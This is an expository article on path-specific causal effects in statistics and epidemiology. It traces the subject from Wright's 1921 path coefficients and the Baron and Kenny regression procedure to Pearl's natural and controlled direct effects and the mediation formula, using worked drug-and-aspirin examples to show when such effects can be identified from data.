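# Path-Specific Causal Effects and When They Can Be Identified

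## Causal graphs, interventions and identifiable effects

A path-specific causal effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen causal paths. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed the idea to study how treatments work. A version of it comes up in discrimination cases, and computer scientists have used it to limit the paths through which a decision policy or an artificial agent may pursue its goal. Defining such an effect takes some care, and estimating it from data is harder and sometimes impossible.

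*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. If more patients recover with the drug than without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the drug itself and how much comes through the aspirin. The manufacturer may want to know whether the drug would still work if chemists eliminated the headache and patients took aspirin only for their other reasons. An ordinary placebo-controlled trial can't answer this because it measures only the combined benefit of both routes.

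### Graphs and equations

Let A be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug), M aspirin and Y recovery. M is the mediator, the variable that lies between treatment and outcome. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Here the arrows are A→M, M→Y and A→Y. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so the parents of Y are A and M. A directed path follows the arrows forward. Two directed paths lead from A to Y, the single arrow A→Y and the chain A→M→Y. The graph is acyclic, meaning no directed path returns to its starting node.

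The graph includes the headache only as part of the arrow A→M, which a researcher who recorded headaches could split in two. Whether an effect counts as "direct" therefore always depends on which variables are in the graph, and A→Y combines every mechanism that bypasses aspirin. The strong assumptions are about what the graph omits. For example, if we draw no common cause of M and Y, we assume that no trait of the patients, such as general caution about their health, affects both their aspirin use and their recovery.

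Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write this graph as three structural equations:

A = f_A(ε_A),  M = f_M(A, ε_M),  Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

The functions can have any form. The noise terms ε represent everything else that makes one patient differ from another. The equations and a patient's noise values fully determine all three variables, so randomness comes only from differences between patients. The equations and the probability distribution of the noise form a structural causal model.

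An intervention that sets A to a, usually written do(a), replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The assumption that the other equations still hold after the intervention is called autonomy, and it can fail. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, mention the case in which giving a treatment changes how the outcome is reported, and therefore changes f_Y.

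### Counterfactuals and the total effect

The altered equations define counterfactuals. Y(a) is the value Y would take for a given patient if someone set A to a, and M(a) is the same thing for aspirin. Y(a, m) is the patient's outcome if someone set both the drug and the aspirin. In terms of the equations:

M(a) = f_M(a, ε_M),  Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, ε_Y),  Y(a) = Y(a, M(a))

The last identity holds because, when only the drug is set, the patient takes whatever aspirin that drug status leads to. The algebra also allows different treatment values in the two places, which gives the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')). Most definitions of path-specific effects are based on this quantity.

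Consistency connects these quantities to data. If a patient had A = a, then the observed Y equals Y(a), and if the patient also had M = m, it equals Y(a, m). This requires "setting A to a" to have one definite meaning. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a counterexample, since people can come to have a given body mass index in many ways. The notation also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes, which is false for vaccines.

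The total effect of the drug on a single patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which cannot be observed because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes is ever seen. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Researchers usually estimate the average effect instead, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is what "total effect" normally means. A randomized trial can estimate it without observing both outcomes for any patient. Because the drug is assigned at random, the treated group provides a fair sample of everyone's Y(1) and the untreated group a fair sample of everyone's Y(0).

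Without the coin, the comparison can be badly misleading. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a small medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients have hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated ones. But if everyone were given the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if no one were, 40 percent would. The records are misleading because about three quarters of the treated patients were resistant, three times the share in the population. This is confounding, in which a common cause of treatment and outcome produces an association between them that is not the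 effect of one on the other.

### When data determine an effect

A quantity is identifiable if the stated data and assumptions determine it uniquely. One can show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but give the quantity different values. No analysis can then recover it, whatever the sample size.

Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that have different total effects but that observational data alone cannot tell apart. Both use two fair coins, U1 and U2. In the first model, U1 determines whether the patient takes the drug, U2 determines whether the patient recovers, and the drug has no effect. In the second, patients take the drug when the coins match. Those with U1 = 1 recover with or without it, those with U1 = 0 and U2 = 1 recover only if they take it, and the rest never recover. The patients whom the drug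 would help never take it, because their coins do not match. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery therefore makes up a quarter of the patients. If everyone were treated, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

A graph can. In the rival model the coin U1 influences both treatment and recovery, and a graph with no hidden common causes rules that out. For such graphs there is a general recipe. The observational distribution is a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable given its parents. To get the distribution under do(a), strike out the factor for A and put the value a wherever A appears as a parent in the remaining factors:

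P(all other variables | do(a)) = product, over every variable V except A, of P(V | parents of V), with A = a

James Robins introduced this as the g-formula in 1986. Others rediscovered it later, and it also goes by the name of truncated factorization.

The hypertension example shows it at work. Write R for resistance and C for hypertension, and suppose the hospital records both. The observational distribution is P(r) P(c | r) P(a | c) P(y | a, r). Striking out P(a | c), the doctors' habit, and summing over c leaves

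P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ_r P(r) P(Y = 1 | a, r)

With the drug, every resistant patient survives and no other patient does, so the sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of other patients survive, so the sum is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. These are the true figures, calculated from the same records that seemed to favour the drug. Each group must include both treated and untreated patients, because otherwise there are no data for estimating one of the conditional probabilities.

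If the hospital had not recorded resistance, we could adjust for hypertension instead, because it was the only factor affecting survival that influenced the doctors' treatment decisions. Averaging the survival rates of treated patients with and without hypertension, weighted by how common hypertension is, gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, which is again 0.25. Pearl's back-door criterion gives two conditions that make a set of covariates sufficient for this adjustment. The covariates must together block every path that begins with an arrow into A, and none of them may lie downstream of A.

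In the aspirin graph the formula gives

P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_m P(m | a) P(y | a, m)

and if one sets aspirin as well, P(Y(a, m) = y) is simply P(y | a, m). The same value a stands in both factors of the sum, because an intervention on A feeds both of its outgoing arrows at once. So the formula yields the result of every experiment on the drug, the aspirin or both, and the question about routes is still open.

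### What experiments leave undetermined

Even a complete set of experiments cannot settle every causal question, as a second pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In both models, one fair coin assigns the drug and an independent fair coin U determines the patient's type. In model I, the patient recovers if U = 1, whatever the treatment. In model II, a treated patient recovers if U = 1 and an untreated patient recovers if U = 0.

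| Patient's coin U | Share of patients | Model I: Y(0), Y(1) | Model II: Y(0), Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Under both models, half the patients in each arm of any trial recover. In model I the drug affects nobody, while in model II it saves half the patients and kills the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, model I implies that the patient would have died without it too, while model II implies that the patient would have lived. The models differ in the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1), and no trial can observe both outcomes in the same person. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a complete procedure for deciding which counterfactual probabilities can be determined from experiments. The joint distribution cannot be determined this way without a further assumption, such as that the drug never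 harms anyone, which would exclude model II. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats how the two outcomes are paired as the analyst's choice, separate from the part of the model that experiments can test.

There are three kinds of information about a causal system. Observational data give the joint distribution of the variables as they naturally occur. Experiments give the distribution after setting any chosen variables to any chosen values. The full equations with their noise distribution give everything, including joint probabilities of counterfactuals under conflicting treatments. The equations determine the experimental results, which include the observational distribution as the case where no variable is set. The reverse almost never holds. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the models in which a lower kind of information determines a higher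 one form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Exceptions do exist. For example, if Y merely copies A, experiments reveal everything about the system. The theorem concerns data without assumptions, so it does not conflict with the g-formula, which uses a graph to derive experimental results from observational data.

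"All possible experiments" ordinarily means trials that set a variable to one value for everything downstream of it. Steen and Vansteelandt have such trials in mind when they write that neither experimental nor observational data carry information about Y(a, M(a')) for two different treatment values. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim consider a stronger kind of experiment, in which the experimenter controls separately what each outgoing arrow of A transmits. From such experiments one could learn the joint distribution of Y(a, m) and M(a'), though still not that of Y(0) and Y(1). They are possible only where something in the system allows this separate control, which for the headache drug would require a way to switch off the headache and nothing else.

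Where no such means exists, researchers usually fall back on assumptions about the noise, most often that the noise terms are mutually independent. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a strong assumption, although it looks mild to anyone used to regression. They count free parameters in a model with a covariate C, a treatment and an outcome, all binary. The joint distribution of all the counterfactuals has 127. Assuming no unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome leaves 123, and this assumption is enough to identify the total effect if there are patients in both arms at each level of C. Assuming independent noise leaves 19. Most of the 104 further restrictions link counterfactuals from incompatible situations. In the hospital setting, one of them would be that whether a patient would get the drug if she had hypertension is independent of whether she would survive if she did not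 have it. No trial could check that, because no patient both has and lacks hypertension. Unlike the total effect, Y(a, M(a')), which combines the drug in one world with the aspirin in another, often cannot be identified without these extra restrictions.

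## Linear path analysis from 1921 and why path coefficients mislead

In 1918, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced a way to divide effects among causal routes, long before anyone wrote down a nested counterfactual. He set it out more fully in 1921. Wright wanted to compare the different connections between two variables, but a correlation combines them all (Dong, 2024, *Wright's path analysis*).

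### Wright's multiplication rule

The analyst draws the arrows from what is known about the system and assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. The weight on an arrow is its path coefficient. Wright measured every variable in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the effect by 0.3 standard deviations, with the other parents held fixed. A path's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it, and the correlation between two variables is the sum of these products over all the paths that connect them.

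Wright's simplest application concerned guinea pigs, which weigh less at birth when they come from large litters. Geary (1975), in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*, reworks the numbers. The correlation between litter size and average birth weight is −0.66. In Wright's diagram, a large litter slows growth before birth (−0.59), and growth raises weight (0.87). A large litter also goes with a shorter gestation (−0.48), and gestation raises weight (0.32). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives −0.51 through growth and −0.15 through gestation, which add up to the correlation of −0.66. Wright concluded that litter size affects weight more than three times as strongly through growth as through gestation.

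But nobody had measured growth. Geary points out that "rate of growth" was a name for whatever completed the equation for weight. Regressing weight on litter size and gestation alone gives litter size the same coefficient, −0.51. So the "growth" route stands for every route from litter size to weight that bypasses gestation.

Some paths contribute to the correlation between two variables but not to the effect of one on the other. In 1920 Wright analysed the coat patterns of guinea pigs from the same litter, which resemble each other because the animals share parents and surroundings. Each of these common causes adds a term to the correlation, although no guinea pig's coat changes its sibling's. The effect of one variable on another includes only paths that follow the arrows forward. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, derives this by applying Wright's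 rule to the graph after an intervention has removed the arrows into the cause.

The method caught on slowly. Karl Pearson, who dominated statistics at the time, regarded causation as just perfect correlation, and Dong adds that Wright's contemporaries had little experience using diagrams to prove results. Social scientists adopted the method in the 1960s.

For a treatment A, a mediator M and an outcome Y, the linear model is

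M = αA + ε_M,  Y = βA + γM + ε_Y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (β + αγ)A + γε_M + ε_Y

Raising A by one unit therefore raises Y by β + αγ, the total effect. The direct effect is β, and the indirect effect, along A→M→Y, is αγ. The variables can be in their natural units, which is usually preferable because a standardized coefficient changes with the spread of the variables, even if the mechanism stays the same.

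### The Baron and Kenny procedure

Psychologists mostly learned to test for mediation from *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986). Its procedure regresses M on A, then Y on A, then Y on both A and M. To establish mediation, A must affect M in the first regression and Y in the second, and M must affect Y in the third. The coefficient of A must also be smaller in the third regression than in the second. If it falls to zero, Baron and Kenny call the mediation perfect.

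These regressions give two estimates of the indirect effect. The difference method subtracts the coefficient of A in the third regression from its coefficient in the second. The product method multiplies the slope of M on A by the coefficient of M in the third regression. Baron and Kenny give Sobel's significance test for the product, which uses the standard error √(γ̂²s_α² + α̂²s_γ²), where hats mark estimates and s_α and s_γ are their standard errors.

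With linear regression, the two methods always agree. Suppose least squares gives M = α̂A + v and Y = β̂A + γ̂M + w, leaving out the constants. Then Y = (β̂ + α̂γ̂)A + γ̂v + w. Least squares makes both v and w uncorrelated with A, so β̂ + α̂γ̂ must be the slope from regressing Y on A alone. Subtracting β̂ from that slope leaves the product α̂γ̂. In the guinea pig data, −0.66 − (−0.51) and −0.48 × 0.32 both come to −0.15. The two methods agree in any data set, whether or not the causal model is right, so their agreement is not evidence for the model.

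Even when the model is right, the requirement that A affect Y in the second regression fails if β = −αγ, because the two routes are both active but cancel, making the total effect zero. A larger problem is that Baron and Kenny don't mention common causes of the mediator and outcome, although Kenny and Charles Judd had stressed them in 1981. Baron and Kenny list only two assumptions, that the analyst measures the mediator without error and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, most researchers in psychology and the social sciences ignored common causes because the famous 1986 article left them out.

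### Confounding that randomization leaves in place

Pearl uses the example of an educational programme (A) that may raise exam scores (Y) partly by getting students to do more homework (M). Suppose researchers assign the programme by coin toss, and let U be a student's diligence, which nobody records. Let

M = A + U,  Y = U

The programme (A) adds an hour of homework (M), and diligent students do more homework and score higher. Neither the programme nor the homework affects scores (Y), so the true indirect effect is 0. In this example, Y = M − A for every student, so a regression of Y on A and M fits perfectly, with a coefficient of −1 for the programme and +1 for homework. The product method therefore gives an indirect effect of 1 × 1 = 1, and the difference method gives the same wrong answer, 0 − (−1) = 1.

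The −1 arises because the analysis compares students who do the same amount of homework. Among those who do three hours, students in the programme have U = 2, because the programme accounts for one of their hours, and the others have U = 3. The coin toss made students in and outside the programme equally diligent on average, but holding homework fixed in the analysis matches less diligent students in the programme with more diligent ones outside it. An experiment that assigned both the programme and the homework would find no effect of either.

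Baron and Kenny's test would stop here because the total effect is zero, but it would continue if the programme also raised scores directly, so that Y = A + U. Then Y equals M for every student, and the third regression gives a coefficient of 0 for the programme and 1 for homework. This result meets all the conditions for perfect mediation, even though homework has no effect on scores and the programme's whole effect is direct.

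These examples are extreme because M has no noise of its own, but the general case works the same way. Suppose A is randomized and the noise terms of M and Y are correlated, and let δ be the slope of ε_Y on ε_M, so that ε_Y = δε_M + a remainder. Since ε_M = M − αA, the equation for Y becomes

Y = (β − αδ)A + (γ + δ)M + remainder

The regression gives these coefficients. The estimated direct effect is too low by αδ and the estimated indirect effect is too high by the same amount, so their sum, the total effect, is still correct. Confounding of mediator and outcome therefore shifts part of the estimated effect from one path to the other, and data on A, M and Y alone cannot determine how much. If homework in the first example also had noise of its own, with the same variance as diligence, δ would fall from 1 to 1/2 and the coefficients would be −1/2 and +1/2. Recording U and adding it to that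 regression would bring both to zero.

Wright warned against reading regression slopes causally. In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, a decade after his 1921 paper, he examined data on children's IQ, their parents' IQ and the quality of their homes. With parental IQ in the regression, the standardized coefficient of home environment was +0.35 for adopted children and −0.13 for children living with their biological parents. Read causally, these coefficients would mean that a better home helps the first group and harms the second. Wright said that these were prediction equations and that nobody had a right to interpret them biologically. Children raised by their biological parents also inherit those parents' genes, so heredity, which the regression leaves out, is correlated with both parental IQ and the home.

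### Interaction and nonlinear models

Measuring every common cause is still not enough to separate direct from indirect effects if the treatment changes the mediator's effect on the outcome. A patient might use aspirin only when on the headache drug, and recover only with both. This patient recovers with the drug and not without it. If we prevent the patient from taking aspirin, the drug does nothing, so the whole effect appears to run through aspirin. If we instead make the patient take aspirin in either case, the patient again recovers only with the drug, so the whole effect appears to be direct.

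An interaction between A and M adds a product term to the equation for Y, giving Y = βA + γM + θAM + ε_Y. The effect of A with M held at m is then β + θm, which varies with m. An analyst who omits the product term gets a single coefficient for A that blends these effects in a way that depends on how common each level of M is in the sample.

Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, consider the case where all three variables are binary, treatment is randomized, there is no confounding, and neither A nor M ever prevents the outcome. A person can then respond to treatment and mediator in 18 ways. In six of these, treatment and mediator interact, as in the aspirin patient. They show that comparing estimates with and without the mediator reliably splits the effect only if the population contains nobody of those six types,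 which no data can confirm.

Another problem arises when the outcome is binary and the analyst uses logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), as a weighted sum. Suppose 10 percent of patients recover with neither drug nor aspirin, 50 percent with either one alone and 90 percent with both. The odds are 1/9, 1 and 9, so each medicine multiplies them by 9 whether or not the patient takes the other. The logistic model fits exactly, with a coefficient of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for each medicine. A linear model of the recovery rate also fits exactly, since each medicine adds 40 percentage points. Assume that the drug is randomized and there is no confounding. The table gives the estimates for two cases. In the first, half the patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug. In the second, the drug raises aspirin use from a quarter of patients to three quarters.

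| Estimate | Aspirin use stays at 1/2 | Aspirin use rises from 1/4 to 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, log odds | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Coefficient of drug with aspirin in the regression, log odds | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Indirect effect, difference method, log odds | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Indirect effect, product method, linear regression for aspirin | 0 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect, product method, logistic regression for aspirin | 0 | 4.8 |
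| Indirect effect on recovery rate, linear regression, either method | 0 | 0.2 |

In the first case the drug does not change aspirin use, so it has no indirect effect through aspirin, yet the difference method gives an indirect effect of −0.5. This happens because the odds ratio in a mixed population is not an average of the odds ratios in its parts. The drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 9 both among aspirin users and among everyone else, but overall recovery rises from 30 to 70 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. In the second case the methods give three different answers, one of which is larger than the total effect. A linear analysis of the same patients avoids these problems and divides the total effect of 0.6 on the recovery rate into 0.4 direct and 0.2 indirect.

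Medical researchers often work with odds ratios and similar measures. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of education and breast cancer that used a proportional hazards model, which compares disease rates by their ratio. When the researchers adjusted for known risk factors such as childlessness, the association was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that these factors largely explained it, but an adjusted ratio can't support that inference by itself. Pearl judges that every attempt to extend the product and difference rules to nonlinear models has led to distorted and conflicting results, which is why later theorists defined direct and indirect effects by counterfactuals instead of coefficients.

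### Where coefficients work and how researchers use them now

In a correctly specified linear model without confounding, Wright's rule gives every path a well-defined effect, the product of its coefficients, and regression can estimate it. This holds for any number of mediators, and even for some paths whose effects are unidentifiable when the equations can take any form. With confounding, the path effects still exist in the linear model, but regression no longer recovers them. The linear model also assumes what Pearl calls effect homogeneity, meaning that everyone responds to a given change by the same amount, which would be a strong assumption about a drug.

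Researchers still routinely use coefficient methods. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a scoping review focused on California, examined nine mediation studies, of which four used the product method and three the difference method. Only four of the nine discussed their assumptions explicitly. *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain* rated the statistical methods of 32 out of 34 studies as appropriate, but found that only 20 had controlled for possible confounders and just two had established that the exposure changed before the mediator did. Both reviews are small, and neither gives a rate for research in general.

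*Causal mediation analysis*, a 2025 guide for practitioners, describes the older methods as still prevalent but limited and prone to bias, and recommends counterfactual methods that allow for interaction and for outcomes that are not continuous. The organizers of *Rethinking Mediation* (2026), an Association for Psychological Science symposium, described mediation analysis as "central yet contested" in psychology. Better models of the outcome do not remove confounding. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) fits a separate, highly flexible regression in each arm of a trial, which accounts for interactions, but it must still adjust for every baseline trait that might affect both mediator and outcome.

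## Controlled and natural direct effects, 1992 to 2001

The counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects began in epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased estimate. They also showed that randomizing the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where every patient gets the drug and a placebo at different times.

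A crossover trial shows each patient's outcome under both treatments, if the first period has no effect on the second. Suppose a patient uses aspirin only when on the drug and recovers only when on the drug. The trial shows that M(0) = 0, M(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. It does not show Y(1, 0), the outcome with the drug alone, or Y(0, 1), the outcome with aspirin alone, because the patient never tried either.

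Those missing outcomes determine how the effect divides between the routes. For a single patient, there are four quantities to consider:

Pure direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)

Total indirect effect = Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))

Pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)

Total direct effect = Y(1) − Y(0, M(1))

A pure effect is what one route does for an untreated patient while the other route stays off. A total effect is what a treated patient loses when that route is switched off, so it includes anything the two routes achieve only together. The first two quantities add up to Y(1) − Y(0), and so do the last two. Four kinds of patient fit the crossover record above, and the effect divides differently in each:

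| Patient recovers with | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Pure direct | Total indirect | Pure indirect | Total direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug, with or without aspirin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aspirin, with or without the drug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Randomizing aspirin as well as the drug is not generally enough to identify the pure direct effect. The trial gives the average of Y(1, 0) over all patients, but the pure direct effect requires Y(1, 0) for patients who would not take aspirin if untreated, and Y(1, 1) for the others. The trial is enough if the drug and aspirin do not interact in any patient, because the drug then has the same effect on each patient with or without aspirin.

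To observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, an experimenter would have to withhold the drug, note how much aspirin the patient takes, return the patient to their original state, and then give the drug with that same amount of aspirin. Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that returning the patient to their original state is usually impossible, for instance when the outcome is death.

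According to Pearl, this result led researchers to dismiss these effects as having no empirical content and abandon them for nine years. Pearl wrote in 2000 that the concept of an indirect effect had no operational meaning, but he published a definition of one in 2001.

### Prescriptive and descriptive effects

Pearl's 2001 paper distinguishes two ways of holding aspirin fixed. The prescriptive way gives everyone the same chosen amount, and leads to the controlled direct effect. The descriptive way leaves each patient at the amount they would take without the drug, and leads to the natural direct effect. For a change from A = 0 to A = 1, the population averages are

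Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The natural direct and indirect effects are Robins and Greenland's pure direct and indirect effects under new names. Some later papers combine the two vocabularies. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* has "pure natural" and "total natural" effects.

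For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated and recovers only with both medicines, the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is zero without aspirin and 1 with it. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effects, but a manufacturer planning to remove the headache needs the natural effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for their own reasons.

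Pearl also explains why direct effects are useful even though patients experience the total effect. In Hesslow's 1976 example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other factors. The direct effect is a more stable biological fact, and researchers can apply it from one society to another.

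In discrimination law, the legal standard itself uses the descriptive reading. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court said that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In a hiring example, let A be sex, with men as the baseline, let M be qualifications, and let Y be whether the applicant is hired. The natural direct effect is then the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated their applications as if they came from women, with each man's qualifications unchanged. The natural indirect effect is the change in that rate if employers still treated them as men but their qualifications followed the pattern found among women. The indirect effect also predicts the hiring gap that would remain if a law kept employers from learning an applicant's sex.

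There is no controlled indirect effect. Setting aspirin to a fixed level blocks the route through aspirin and leaves the direct route, but the arrow A→Y contains no variable that can be set to block the direct route. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give an indirect effect either. If the drug did not change aspirin use but worked better in people who take aspirin, the total effect would exceed CDE(0) even though aspirin mediated none of it.

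The natural effects do provide a way to divide the total effect (TE), which is much of their appeal, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains. Averaging the patient-level identities gives two decompositions:

TE = natural direct effect + total indirect effect

TE = natural indirect effect + total direct effect

Pearl writes the first decomposition as TE = NDE − NIE_r, where NIE_r is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. The two forms agree because NIE_r is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(1)], the negative of the total indirect effect. In a linear model without interaction, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the pure and total versions are equal, and the direct and indirect effects reduce to Wright's β and αγ.

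### The mediation formula

Only one term in the natural direct effect is hard to obtain. A trial of the drug gives E[Y(0)], but E[Y(1, M(0))] combines two treatment values. For the graph with arrows A→M, M→Y and A→Y and no others, the derivation takes three steps:

E[Y(1, M(0))]

(1) = Σ_m E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m)

(2) = Σ_m E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m)  **[needs cross-world independence]**

(3) = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0)

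Step 1 groups patients by how much aspirin they would take without the drug and averages over the groups. It follows from the law of total probability and the fact that Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(1, m) for a patient whose M(0) is m. Step 2 replaces each group's average outcome with the average for all patients. This is valid if Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), meaning that a patient's aspirin use without the drug does not help predict how that patient would do with the drug and a given amount of aspirin. Step 3 replaces experimental results with observed frequencies, which is valid when there is no ordinary confounding.

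Subtracting E[Y(0)] gives the mediation formula for the direct effect, and exchanging the two treatment values gives the one for the indirect effect:

NDE = Σ_m CDE(m) P(m | A = 0), where CDE(m) = E[Y | A = 1, m] − E[Y | A = 0, m]

NIE = Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, m] {P(m | A = 1) − P(m | A = 0)}

The natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each level of the mediator is without treatment. The formula for the natural indirect effect generalizes the product method to relationships of any shape. It multiplies the average outcome at each level of the mediator by the change the treatment makes in how common that level is, then adds up the results.

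The independent-error model guarantees step 2. M(0) = f_M(0, ε_M) depends only on the noise in the aspirin equation, and Y(1, m) = f_Y(1, m, ε_Y) depends only on the noise in the recovery equation. Because the model assumes the two noise terms are independent, the counterfactuals are independent too. Robins and Richardson show that under the single-world model, steps 1 and 3 still hold but step 2 does not follow.

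### A worked example

Suppose that a trial randomizes the drug, nothing confounds aspirin and recovery, and the results are as follows.

| | Share taking aspirin | Recovery rate without aspirin | Recovery rate with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Drug | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The four averages that enter the definitions are

E[Y(0)] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

E[Y(1)] = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

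E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24

The total effect is 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48. The controlled direct effect is 0.1 if nobody takes aspirin and 0.5 if everyone does. The natural direct effect is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, which leaves a total indirect effect of 0.30. In the other decomposition, the natural (pure) indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, which leaves a total direct effect of 0.38.

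So the share of the effect that runs through aspirin is about 63 percent (0.30/0.48) or about 21 percent (0.10/0.48), depending on the question. If the manufacturer eliminated the headache, the drug's effect would fall by 0.30. Patients who got no drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take would gain 0.10. Pearl describes the larger share as the part of the effect for which mediation is necessary, and the smaller as the part that mediation is sufficient to explain. Some researchers define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which here would be 0.30. Pearl objects that this difference describes the step from drug to no drug, while the total and direct effects describe the step from no drug to drug.

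The two pure effects, 0.18 and 0.10, add up to 0.28, which is 0.20 less than the total effect. The remaining 0.20 comes from patients who recover only if the drug both increases their aspirin use and works together with the aspirin. Aspirin raises the recovery rate by 0.6 among patients on the drug and by 0.2 among the others, an interaction of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The drug raises aspirin use by 0.5, so the interaction contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The first decomposition counts this contribution as indirect and the second counts it as direct, and the data provide no reason to prefer either choice.

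Tyler VanderWeele avoids the choice by dividing the total effect into four parts. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for binary variables. The 0.20 becomes a separate part, the mediated interaction, and the pure indirect effect stays at 0.10. The natural direct effect of 0.18 splits into a CDE(0) of 0.10 and a "reference interaction" of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which comes from patients who would take aspirin even without the drug. The drawback is that the split depends on which level of the mediator serves as the reference.

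All the natural effects here rely on step 2, which can fail unnoticed. Suppose that the fifth of patients who would take aspirin without the drug are the same fifth who would recover on the drug without aspirin, that they would also recover with both, and that everything else is independent. Every entry in the table stays the same, as does the result of any trial that sets the drug, the aspirin or both. If the drug caused no headache, only this fifth would take aspirin. They would recover, and the other patients would not, because none of them can recover on the drug alone. The recovery rate would be 20 percent instead of the predicted 32, and the natural direct effect would be 0.06 instead of 0.18. Robins and Richardson give a similar example, in which no experiment on the variables in the graph could reveal the error. Without the assumption, the data only confine the natural direct effect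 to a range.

### Measured covariates and sequential ignorability

In practice, some traits will affect both aspirin use and recovery. If researchers have measured them, they can apply the mediation formula within each group of similar patients and average over the groups. With C for the measured covariates,

NDE = Σ_c Σ_m {E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]} P(m | A = 0, c) P(c)

Step 2 now requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0) only among patients with the same C. The treatment must not affect C. If the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the natural effects generally cannot be identified, even with independent noise.

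Applied researchers usually list four requirements. Given the covariates, there must be no unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome, of mediator and outcome, or of treatment and mediator, and the treatment must not affect any confounder of mediator and outcome. According to the scoping review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, identifying the total effect requires only the first condition, identifying controlled direct effects requires the first two, and identifying natural effects requires all four.

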